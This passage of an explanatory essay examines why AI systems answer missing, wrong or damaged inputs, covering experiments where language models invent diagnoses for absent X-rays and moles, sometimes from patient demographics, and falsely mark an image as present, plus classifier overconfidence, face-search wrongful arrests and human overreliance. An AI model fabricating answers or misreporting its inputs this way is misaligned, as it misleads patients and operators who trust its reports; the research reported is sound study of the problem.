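Vohra repeated the experiment with newer models and added a sentence about the patient. He gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same kind of prompt for a chest X-ray, a brain MRI and a skin mole, again with no image. The added sentence described the patient as 32 or 65 years old, a man or a woman, and white, Black or "brown". One version of each prompt left it out. Each model answered every version 100 times, for 11,700 replies in all. The models had to fill in a form with separate fields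 for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present.

Without a description of the patient, Claude never gave a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 made one up in 11% of the chest X-ray replies and 19% of the skin replies, and Gemini did so in about 6% of the X-ray replies. The added sentence had very different effects on the three models:

- Claude still refused for most patients. But when the prompt about a mole began "I am a 65-year-old white man", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies.
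- GPT-5.4 made up diagnoses for every type of patient and every type of image. For 32-year-old Black patients asking about a chest X-ray, 77 of 100 replies named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.
- Gemini made up a diagnosis in at most 3 of 100 replies for any of the patients described.

These diagnoses resemble population statistics. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra notes that his experiment cannot distinguish a model that has learned accurate disease rates from one that has absorbed biases in its training text. Either way, the patient is misled, because they asked what their image shows and got an answer based on their age, sex and race. One of Claude's replies gave the diagnosis as "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)".

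Changing one word in the prompt greatly affected Claude's replies but barely affected GPT-5.4's. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion" in the prompt that had produced 94 melanoma diagnoses, Claude refused all 100 times. GPT-5.4 diagnosed a 65-year-old brown woman with a harmless growth in 62% of replies about a "mole" and 65% of replies about a "lesion". A developer who tested Claude only with the word "lesion" could have concluded that it was safe.

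In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma replies, the reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing, but the form's diagnosis field still named the disease. All 100 replies to that prompt also marked the image as present on the form. A doctor who read the reasoning might treat one of those 62 replies as a refusal, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would record a suspected melanoma.

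Vohra cautions against comparing his rates with those of earlier benchmarks, because both the form and the line about an attachment could have changed the replies. The form's question about whether an image is present may prompt some refusals, for example. Lower rates than in Phantom-0 therefore do not establish that models have improved. Both experiments used imaginary patients, so nobody received treatment because of the replies.

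### Unrelated and damaged images

A missing image is the simplest case, since software could in principle count the attachments. A wrong image is harder to deal with. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical images, documents, videos and other material. They paired each question with the right image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field, and a black rectangle.

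They report the mirage rate as a share of all the pairs, including those with the right image. Only three quarters of the pairs were invalid, so a model that never refused would score 75%. Multiplying the rate by 4/3 gives the share of invalid pairs that each model answered. The table shows this share for four of the models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that asked the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering.

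| Model | Invalid pairs answered, ordinary prompt | Invalid pairs accepted as related when asked to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99% | 81% |

The stronger models could usually tell that an image was wrong when the prompt asked them to check, yet they answered anyway when it did not. Gemma3-4B, a much smaller model, accepted most of the invalid images even when asked. (Miah and colleagues also built a separate detector, which does not depend on the model's willingness to refuse.)

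The figures for the ordinary prompt probably overstate the models' mistakes somewhat. An automated judge looked only for uncertainty in the replies, so it may have counted some replies as mistakes even though they confidently pointed out the mismatch. In some of the invalid pairs, the mismatch was also hard to detect. If a question asks whether the heart is enlarged and the image is another patient's chest X-ray, the model can give an answer that is correct for that other patient.

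However, such pairs cannot account for the whole result, because pictures from the same field made up only a third of the invalid pairs. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of those, it must also have answered about 65% of the pairs with black rectangles or pictures from other fields. For GPT-5.4, the figure is 95%.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the other large test of wrong and blank images, found a wider range. Ten models answered 45% to 88% of questions about invalid images before the paper's proposed retraining. These rates may be more trustworthy because the automated judge compared each reply with a description of the image the model had actually received, and the researchers checked the judge against 420 human labels.

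The right image can also be too damaged to use, like the pixelated still of the New York beer suspect. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took questions that models could answer and made them unanswerable. For one set, based on university-level science questions, they masked, cropped or blurred the images, or rewrote the questions to require information missing from the images. Two models independently checked that the altered questions were unanswerable, and human annotators reviewed a sample.

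With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 1.2% of the unanswerable questions in this set, and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the prompt stated consequences for wrong answers, these figures rose to 41.7% and 37.2%. The warning also lowered GPT-5's score on the answerable questions from 68.3% to 61.8%, but lowered Claude's by only one point.

Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline to answer when the evidence was absent. When it was damaged or contradictory, they tended to piece together an answer from what remained. This may be hard to discourage because it is often the right response to slightly damaged input. A person reading a smudged label, for example, also fills in the missing letters and is usually correct.

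### Correct answers without the image

If a model happens to give the right answer about a missing image, the fault will probably go unnoticed, whereas a wrong answer can reveal it later. Suppose nine out of ten chest X-rays at a clinic are normal, and the connection that sends them to a model breaks. If the model answers "normal" every time, it will be right 90% of the time, and staff who spot-check a few answers may find nothing wrong until it misses a patient with pneumonia.

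*MIRAGE* found a similar weakness in standard tests. It ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 44% without them.

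Lucky guesses explain part of this. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 65% with the scans would therefore keep 77% of its accuracy by guessing without them. But luck cannot explain the MicroVQA result, because guessing among five options would give only about 20%. The models must have used clues in the questions, or been trained on some of the questions and answers.

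To test how well a model could do using only such clues, the researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The questions came from ReXVQA, the largest public set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and its accuracy was more than 10% above the radiologists' average. It also wrote explanations for its answers that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

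The text-only model cannot read X-rays, so its result is a finding about the test. The comparison was also uneven, because the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn how the test's writers tended to phrase right and wrong options. A radiologist would have no reason to study those habits. The model would presumably lose its advantage with a real patient, whose symptoms don't come with four options. Even so, a high score on ReXVQA does not establish that a model looks at X-rays.

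Test designers have tried to remove questions that a model can answer without the image by telling a model that the image is missing, asking it to guess, and discarding the questions it gets right. Researchers found that this method misses many of them. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when told to guess than when it received the same question without being told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers think the model may use subtler patterns in the questions when it responds as though an image were there, but they did not examine its internal workings to confirm this.

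B-Clean, a proposed stricter filter, discards every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image and without a warning that it is missing. Applying it to three benchmarks with three models left only about a quarter of the questions. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

The filter exaggerates that fall, so the fall does not prove that the model had hardly used the images. The filter also discards questions that the model guessed correctly or could have answered properly from the image. The remaining questions are ones that all three models got wrong without the image, including some whose wording points to the wrong option. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models involved, and they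 do not claim that models never use images.

An operator faces the same difficulty with a single answer, even an accurate one. The most reliable check is a record of which file the model received.

### The wrong code

The same problem can arise without images. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on programming tasks that did not match the supplied code, as might happen if a programmer opened the wrong project. The model tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI had not intended this but considered it arguably benign, because the model made a good-faith attempt at the task and did not falsely claim to have succeeded.

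If a programmer opens the wrong project and an AI system writes a new program in it, the program is of little use, and a short message about the mismatch would have saved time. But the programmer would at least see many new files where they expected a small change. A patient whose photograph failed to upload has no similar sign of the error, because the answer looks just like the one they were expecting.

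## Why does a system answer instead of failing?

A spreadsheet returns an error if a formula expects a number and finds a word. Neural networks, the models behind most of the systems described so far, rarely fail this way. They work on lists of numbers, and software can turn almost any picture, recording or text into such a list. The network multiplies and adds the numbers in the same way whether they came from a chest X-ray or a blank page, and produces an output either way. Only some kinds of system can indicate in that output that the input was unsuitable.

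### Forced choice in classifiers

A classifier computes a raw score for each class it knows. It then usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If the raw scores for K classes are s₁ to s_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)).

Suppose a model whose only classes are "cat" and "dog" receives a photograph of an aeroplane, and its raw scores are 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Since exp(6) is about 403.4 and exp(1) about 2.7, the probability of "cat" is 403.4 / 406.1, or about 99.3%. The two probabilities must add up to one, leaving none for "neither", so the 99.3% means only that "cat" scored well above "dog".

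Softmax also discards how high the scores were. Scores of −94 and −99 would give 99.3% as well, because only the difference between them matters. Even if the network gave aeroplanes very low scores for both animals, the probabilities would not show it.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf measured how confident classifiers are about images unrelated to their training data. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its confidence, the probability it gave its top class, averaged 94.9% on new photographs of the same ten kinds. It averaged 80.0% on house numbers, 73.8% on classrooms and 82.5% on random noise. An even split over ten classes would give 10%. Another network, trained on handwritten digits, averaged 82.1% on letters and 65.4% on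 clothing.

Confidence was lower on the unrelated images, so it helps somewhat in telling whether an input is unusual. How much it helps depends on the task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) reports that confidence, used as an out-of-distribution score, had an average AUROC of 0.91 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but 0.79 for networks trained on a similar dataset with 100 classes.

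### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that extreme inputs can produce high confidence in ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero when it is negative. If all the numbers in almost any input are multiplied by a factor α, the softmax probability of some class approaches 100% as α grows.

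This happens because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The points where a unit switches between zero and a positive output divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Increasing α moves the input outwards along a straight line, which eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the fastest-growing score pulls further ahead.

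For example, suppose that along one such line the "cat" score is 0.5α + 1 and the "dog" score is 0.3α + 2.

| α | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 31% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 73% |
| 30 | 16 | 11 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 99.99% |

The original input looked slightly more like a dog, but the "cat" score grows faster and eventually passes the "dog" score, even though the input gains no cat-like features.

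The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have the same weights within a region. If two did, their scores would stay a fixed distance apart and neither class could approach 100% confidence. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement, since a normally trained network is very unlikely to break it unless its output is constant. The theorem holds for "almost any" input, which excludes the rare directions in which the two fastest-growing scores increase at exactly the same rate.

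A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Here it only raises the α at which the network becomes overconfident. With a temperature of 10, the network in the example reaches 99.3% confidence at α = 255 instead of α = 30.

Pixel values have a maximum, so images can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to them. But they multiplied random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. So noise can get high confidence even when it is a valid image, though an operator is unlikely to submit an image like these by accident.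 The theorem may matter more for inputs with no fixed maximum, such as a laboratory measurement that someone enters in milligrams instead of grams.

On more realistic images, confidence often falls instead. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets, with changes such as replacing photographs with sketches. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions generally moved closer to a constant. That constant was often close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

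Their explanation is that unfamiliar images lack the patterns that a network's later layers respond to, so the signal from the image weakens as it passes through those layers. The output then depends mostly on fixed numbers that the network adds regardless of the input. This is compatible with the theorem about inputs multiplied by a large factor, because that multiplication makes the signal stronger.

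The constant can be dangerous, even though Kang and colleagues describe it as the most cautious prediction available. If nine out of ten training scans were normal, the constant would be 90% "normal", and a patient with an unreadable scan could get an apparently confident all-clear. Networks also don't always drift toward the constant. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network, and the CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained was more confident about noise than about images of classrooms.

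Later work also found ways to change networks so that extreme inputs no longer produce extreme confidence. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard average and spread. Later layers then receive values of limited size however large the input was, so the class scores are limited too. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that networks with this step do not have the problem. Batch normalisation, a similar step that uses averages from the training data, may not prevent it.

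Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in a network that predicts a number, a single layer normalisation anywhere keeps the average prediction within a limit, even infinitely far from the training data. The average is over random starting weights, and the proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained until it stops improving. In their tests on small real networks, predictions away from the data levelled off with layer normalisation and followed a straight line without it.

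Another approach treats the network's weights as uncertain and averages the predictions over many plausible values. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved for two classes that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to keep confidence below a limit that is less than 100%. Far from the data, the difference between the scores grows in proportion to distance, but so does the uncertainty about that difference. Confidence depends on the ratio of the two, which approaches a constant.

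That constant can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, makes the variance grow with the cube of distance instead of the square. The uncertainty then grows faster than the score, and confidence falls towards an even split between the classes.

Most of the inputs in the cases above, such as a drawing or a black rectangle, have ordinary pixel values, so fixes for extreme inputs help little with them. A cat-or-dog network with layer normalisation can still give a picture of an aeroplane scores of 6 and 1 for its two classes.

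### Threshold and top-N face searches

Face recognition software ranks faces instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, but this can create a similar problem. After finding and aligning a face in the probe image, the software scores each face in the gallery by how similar its embedding is to the probe's, and sorts the faces by score. According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's NIST evaluation, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2019), the length of the candidate list is set by a minimum score and a maximum number of candidates.

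*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example of a search whose eight best candidates have scores that fall from 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626 to 0.016. The table compares it with an imaginary search that uses a drawing, where the best score in the gallery is only 0.9.

| Setting | Grother's example | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Return everyone who scores at least 3.0 | 1 candidate | 0 candidates |
| Return the top eight | 8 candidates | 8 candidates |

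If the software has a similarity threshold, it can return an empty list, which amounts to a refusal. A top-eight search returns eight people for any probe image that yields an embedding, as long as the gallery has at least eight. The first result only has to score higher than the others, so it can still be a poor match. Washington County's page did not show scores, so deputies using it could not tell a strong match from a stranger who happened to rank first.

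Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka put the false positive rate of a fixed-length search at 100%, because it returns a set number of candidates even when the person is not in the gallery. They treat this as normal for criminal investigations, where a person is supposed to review every list. The reviewer, rather than the software, has to decide when there is no match, and must be willing to reject all the candidates.

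Police have reason to prefer the fixed-length list, because a threshold strict enough to exclude strangers also excludes many correct matches, especially when the photographs are poor. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka compared eight algorithms on mug shots and on "wild" pictures taken by photojournalists and amateurs. The table gives the share of searches that missed a person who was in the gallery.

| Rule | Mug shots | "Wild" pictures |
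|---|---|---|
| Correct person must rank first, with no minimum score | 0.3% to 1.1% | 3.3% to 8.8% |
| Threshold that limits false positives to 1 search in 100 | 0.4% to 2.8% | 30.6% to 38.1% |

A strict threshold might therefore hide the right person about a third of the time when a detective has a poor picture. A low score can come from a stranger or from a bad photograph of the right person, which is a sensible reason to show weak candidates when the probe is a real photograph. That reason is much weaker for sketches, because they usually fail to bring up the right person anyway.

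Thresholds can also fail on unsuitable images. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face picture that gets a high similarity score against a different person, and he advises keeping anomalous inputs out of neural networks. Cuellar and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong matches mostly became rarer as pictures got worse. One possible explanation is that very small pictures lose most of what distinguishes one face from another, so the network gives them similar embeddings. A threshold that works for mug shots might then accept matches based on poor resolution instead of likeness.

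### How language models continue from a question

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and adds one token to the text. It then repeats the process with the longer text as input. A vision-language model usually works the same way, except that it first converts any picture into embeddings and processes them along with the words. If the picture never arrives, the model has a shorter input but can still calculate the next token.

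Unlike a classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog", a language model can reply "I don't see an image", but that reply has to be more likely than the alternatives. Suppose someone asks what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray that failed to upload, and the model gives a 90% probability to replies that begin "The X-ray shows" and 10% to replies that begin "I don't see an image". After "The X-ray shows", it gives 60% to "a rib fracture" and divides the rest among other findings.

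The overall probability of the rib fracture is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, every user who asks this question will read about a rib fracture. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, about one user in ten will learn that the image is missing. The first few words matter a great deal because "The X-ray shows" is seldom followed by a statement that there is no X-ray.

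The wording of a question makes some answers more likely than others. "What type of fracture" implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. A patient's age, sex and race can also make certain answers more likely, which would fit the diagnoses in Vohra's experiment. If a refusal and a diagnosis were almost equally likely ways to begin a response, changing one word could change which one the system gives. This might be why changing "mole" to "lesion" had such an effect on Claude, though Vohra did not measure these probabilities. Training also affects whether a system answers or refuses, because it can reward a lucky guess more than an admission that the image is missing.

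A strict format rule, such as the integer-only prompts OpenAI described, limits a model much as a fixed list of labels limits a classifier, unless the developer has reserved a number to mean "no valid input".

### Missing outputs and missing checks

Developers could give a classifier an extra output for "none of these", but they would need examples to train it. Collecting pictures of cats and dogs is straightforward, but "everything else" includes aeroplanes, sketches, blank pages and things the developers never thought of. Rashid and colleagues note that an ordinary "none" class is not guaranteed to catch unfamiliar inputs. In a ReLU network, its score is one more linear function in each region, and another class's score may grow faster.

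One method adds a "none" class and calculates its score from the squares of the numbers in the embedding. If those numbers become ten times larger, the ordinary scores grow about tenfold but the "none" score grows about a hundredfold, so "none" eventually has the highest score. For unfamiliar inputs that are less extreme, the method still depends on training with examples of unsuitable images.

A developer can also check the input before the model runs. Control iD, an access-control equipment maker, documents such a check in *Facial Template*. When its software receives a face image for registration, it reports the face's width and position, whether the face is tilted, and how sharp the image is. If it cannot extract an embedding, it returns an error with an explanation. These checks concern image quality, so a sharp, well-centred photograph of the wrong person would presumably pass.

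Face detection is a limited check. A good drawing may well pass because it has eyes, a nose and a mouth in the usual places. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka warn that real databases contain images with no face, images that software cannot decode, pictures turned on their side and faces printed on clothing. In their own test, the best algorithms missed few searches, and some of those involved pictures of objects that were not faces.

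Even when software detects a problem, the next program may carry on. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) sets out NIST's rules for software that compares two faces. If the software finds no face in an image, it must return a failure code but still produce a template, the file that normally holds the embedding. The matching program must accept this template without an error, even if it is empty. This is reasonable in a test, where one bad image should not interrupt millions of comparisons. In a product built the same way, a developer who forgot to check the failure code could pass the template to the matcher and get a similarity score for a picture without a face.

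Many systems also convert files before the model receives them. An image model might require 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. A file of the wrong size would cause an error, so developers add code that crops or stretches every picture to the right dimensions and turns black-and-white images into colour format. A pencil sketch then reaches the model as 150,528 numbers, just like a photograph. If the code replaces a failed upload with zeros, the model receives a black square of the correct size.

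Conversion can also hide evidence that an earlier check could have used. A program could reject a face picture of 32 by 24 pixels for being too small, but after the software enlarges the picture to 224 by 224, it would pass a check on its dimensions. The speech recogniser in MyInterview turned spoken German into English words, so a later program that checked only whether the transcript contained English words would have accepted it. To catch either mistake, a developer would have to check the original picture or recording before converting it.

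## Why do people act on the answer?

Operators might act on an answer to an unsuitable input because it looks like any other answer, because people trust machines too readily, or because their organisations reward them for getting a result. All three could be true at once, but they need different remedies. A warning on the screen might be enough if the problem is how the output looks, but it would do less for a detective under pressure to make an arrest.

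### Answers that look alike

An employer who saw Curious Thing's score of 6 out of 9 could not have known that the candidate had spoken German. A published accuracy figure would not have helped, because developers usually measure accuracy on inputs like the training data. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (2024) notes that people often have to use AI advice on out-of-distribution data, where such figures are unreliable.

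If this is the main problem, people should catch more mistakes when the output shows which answers are doubtful. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, cites earlier experiments that support this. People who supervised image classifiers did worst when an inaccurate model reported high confidence. They also rated that model the least trustworthy, so they presumably knew it made mistakes but could not tell which answers to correct.

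In an experiment published in 2025, Harris and colleagues asked 130 people to supervise a classifier of cats and dogs. Each round showed 15 labelled pictures for 18 seconds. Five of the labels were wrong, and all five had a yellow border to indicate low confidence. Some participants saw mistakes on cats and dogs, while the others saw mistakes on animals such as squirrels, which the model had no label for. Participants lost 25 cents for each picture that still had a wrong label at the end of a round.

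Participants corrected an average of 4.25 of the five mistakes on unfamiliar animals, compared with 4.57 on cats and dogs, although the unfamiliar animals should have been easier, since anyone can see that a squirrel is not a cat. They also spent about half a second less on each correction for the unfamiliar animals. Harris and colleagues suggest that people became complacent because the model flagged its mistakes so reliably, though they acknowledge that such a small difference could be due to chance. Some participants may also have run out of time. Every version had the yellow borders, so the experiment does not measure how much they helped, but even with them, participants left about 15% of the wrong labels on unfamiliar animals uncorrected.

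### What a reviewer can check

Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. This cannot work well for a sketch search, even if the reviewer is skilled and sceptical, because the reviewer has only the sketch to go by. The software has already ranked the candidates by their resemblance to the sketch, so the reviewer can only check that resemblance again.

If the witness did not remember the culprit's jaw and the artist drew a square one, the software will favour men with square jaws, and the reviewer will count the jaw as evidence for the match. A second reviewer, looking at the same drawing, would probably make the same mistake. The witness could compare the candidate with their memory, but any error in that memory may already be in the sketch.

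Review is more useful when the reviewer can see the original evidence. When a detective has pasted new eyes onto a suspect's photograph, a reviewer can compare the proposed match with the unedited picture, if the detective kept it. A doctor can open the scan that a model's report is supposed to describe. A patient can look at their own mole, but usually doesn't know enough to judge the diagnosis.

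An expert can be wrong even with a real picture of the culprit. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, compared surveillance video of a watch thief with hundreds of photographs returned by the state's software. She chose Robert Williams, and Detroit police wrongfully arrested him partly because of her finding. According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), she later testified that she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. These features may well have matched, but the software had selected the photographs for their resemblance to the thief, so a reviewer should expect to find similarities in all of them.

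### Experiments on relying on AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. The Washington Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with prints at the top of a computer's list. Face recognition software also puts its best candidates first, so it could have a similar effect.

In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adult laypeople tasks such as comparing the sizes of large crowds. Participants trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right.

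The earliest experiments to compare OOD inputs with familiar ones date from 2021 and used much simpler models than today's. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained a model for each of three tasks and left one kind of case out of each training set. The two models that made predictions about defendants were trained only on older defendants, and the model that guessed professions from biographies was trained only on longer biographies. For each task, 1,296 people each judged ten familiar cases and ten of the kind left out of training. The table gives accuracy for people without AI help and for the model alone.

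| Task | People, familiar | People, OOD | Model, familiar | Model, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Which of five professions does a biography describe? | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on OOD cases. They also agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions on these cases, consistently in the pretrial task and in some groups in the reoffending task. In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on OOD cases, and how often they agreed with its wrong predictions mostly did not differ significantly.

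There is reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' suggestion that people may have recognised that the model was less reliable for young defendants. Half of the groups decided without seeing the model's predictions, and in the pretrial task these groups also agreed with fewer of its mistakes on OOD cases. They could not have been detecting bad advice, because they saw none. Their own judgements differed more from the model's when the defendant was young.

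On OOD cases in the profession task, people who saw the AI's predictions gave the same wrong answer as the AI more often than people who did not see them, and the result was similar in the pretrial task. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change details, such as a defendant's age, and watch the prediction change. In the tasks about defendants, this made people more likely to say the AI's help was useful, but it did not make their decisions more accurate.

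*You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that people relied more on a model for OOD cases because they thought they themselves were worse at those cases. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation for the profession task, that people may have relied on the model because the OOD biographies were very short and gave them little else to go on. If so, people rely on a system most when they can't judge the input themselves, like a detective with a pixelated still.

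These two experiments are only indirect evidence about invalid inputs. A 22-year-old defendant or a short biography is an unusual but valid input, and the model still did somewhat better than guessing. The squirrels in Harris and colleagues' experiment were invalid inputs because neither available label was right. But the participants knew in advance that the model could not classify other animals, knowledge that operators often lack.

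People do not always defer to software. Many of Harris and colleagues' participants checked the high-confidence pictures as well, and one complained that doing so "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". In another study, workers who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline changed their decisions in response to a risk score but still recognised many of its mistakes.

### Telling people that the system has declined

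When a system refuses an input and passes it to a person, the wording of its message can affect how well the person does. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model scored each photograph for whether it contained an animal, and deferred to a person when the score fell in an uncertain middle range. They showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people, with one of four messages.

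| Message | Share of photographs people judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | About 56% |
| The model deferred, plus its guess | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's guess was right exactly half the time. Seeing only the guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The imbalance seems to arise because people and the model found the same photographs difficult. Without seeing the guess, people agreed with it 69.6% of the time when it was right but only 44.9% of the time when it was wrong, so a wrong guess could change more people's answers. People also followed the guess more often when they were unsure (11.6% of photographs) than when they were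 confident (4.5%).

The message about deferring helped even though the model had deferred on all 80 photographs, so it could not show people which were harder. Bondi and colleagues think it made people concentrate. They do not expect the same results with other data or other users, and even with a gain of 3.5 points, people were wrong on more than a third of the photographs. But the experiment suggests that a system should tell users when it has declined to answer and not show them its guess, unlike a face search that always returns eight candidates.

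### "Investigative lead only"

Many police departments tell officers to treat a face recognition match only as an investigative lead, a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. A New York Police Department memo from March 2012 states that a possible match is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Officers must first take "additional investigative steps", but the department did not specify how many steps were required or how independent of the search they had to be.

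Checking a possible match could involve very little. According to a defence motion in a New York case, officers texted a witness a single photograph of a possible match with the words "Is this the guy…?" When the witness said yes, they made an arrest without holding a line-up. In Washington, D.C., an officer showed a witness one printed photograph of a possible match. The only other evidence in the arrest warrant application was a social media post that suggested the suspect's birthday.

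A proper line-up is better, but its result still depends on the search. If a witness remembers nothing and picks one of six people at random, an innocent suspect has a one in six chance of being chosen. The chance may be much higher if the suspect is there because software searched hundreds of thousands of faces for the one most like the culprit's. A witness who remembers the culprit fairly well could be especially likely to choose the lookalike. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, told The Washington Post that police may in effect "trick" the witness by including such a person.

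This may have happened to Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025. According to ZME Science, a woman had reported that a delivery worker exposed himself to her in her Manhattan building. Investigators ran a blurry still from security video through facial recognition software, which returned six candidates, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. An examiner chose Williams as a possible match. The report included a warning that the match was "not probable cause to arrest". Detectives put his photograph in a line-up anyway, and the woman picked him.

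She had described a man about 1.68 metres tall who weighed about 73 kilograms. Williams is 1.88 metres tall and weighs about 104 kilograms. Police did not check his phone records or contact his employer before arresting him, and phone tower records later placed him in Brooklyn at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The detectives might argue that they followed the rule because they took another step before the arrest. A police spokesman said the department would never arrest someone solely because of face recognition. The warning also gave the detectives no particular reason to doubt this match. If every report has the same warning, officers can't use it to tell whether a match came from a sharp photograph, a blurry still or a drawing, and they may stop noticing it.

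### Eight wrongful arrests

The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition and obtained sufficiently detailed records from 23 of them. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

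Not all of these arrests were mistakes. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four without independent corroboration, and one of those arrested pleaded guilty. The local prosecutor defended the practice and said officers should be able to use common sense. The 23 departments may not be typical, because they were the ones that kept and shared good records.

The newspaper also reviewed eight cases in which police had arrested the wrong person after a match. Police failed to check alibis in six of them, failed to collect important evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two (Lazzaro, 2025, *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*). In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

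Most of the eight cases involved ordinary surveillance pictures, many of poor quality, rather than sketches or edited faces. They are evidence that police rely too much on face recognition in general, not that officers are especially likely to believe answers to invalid inputs. It seems reasonable to expect the same overreliance when police submit a sketch, but these cases don't test that.

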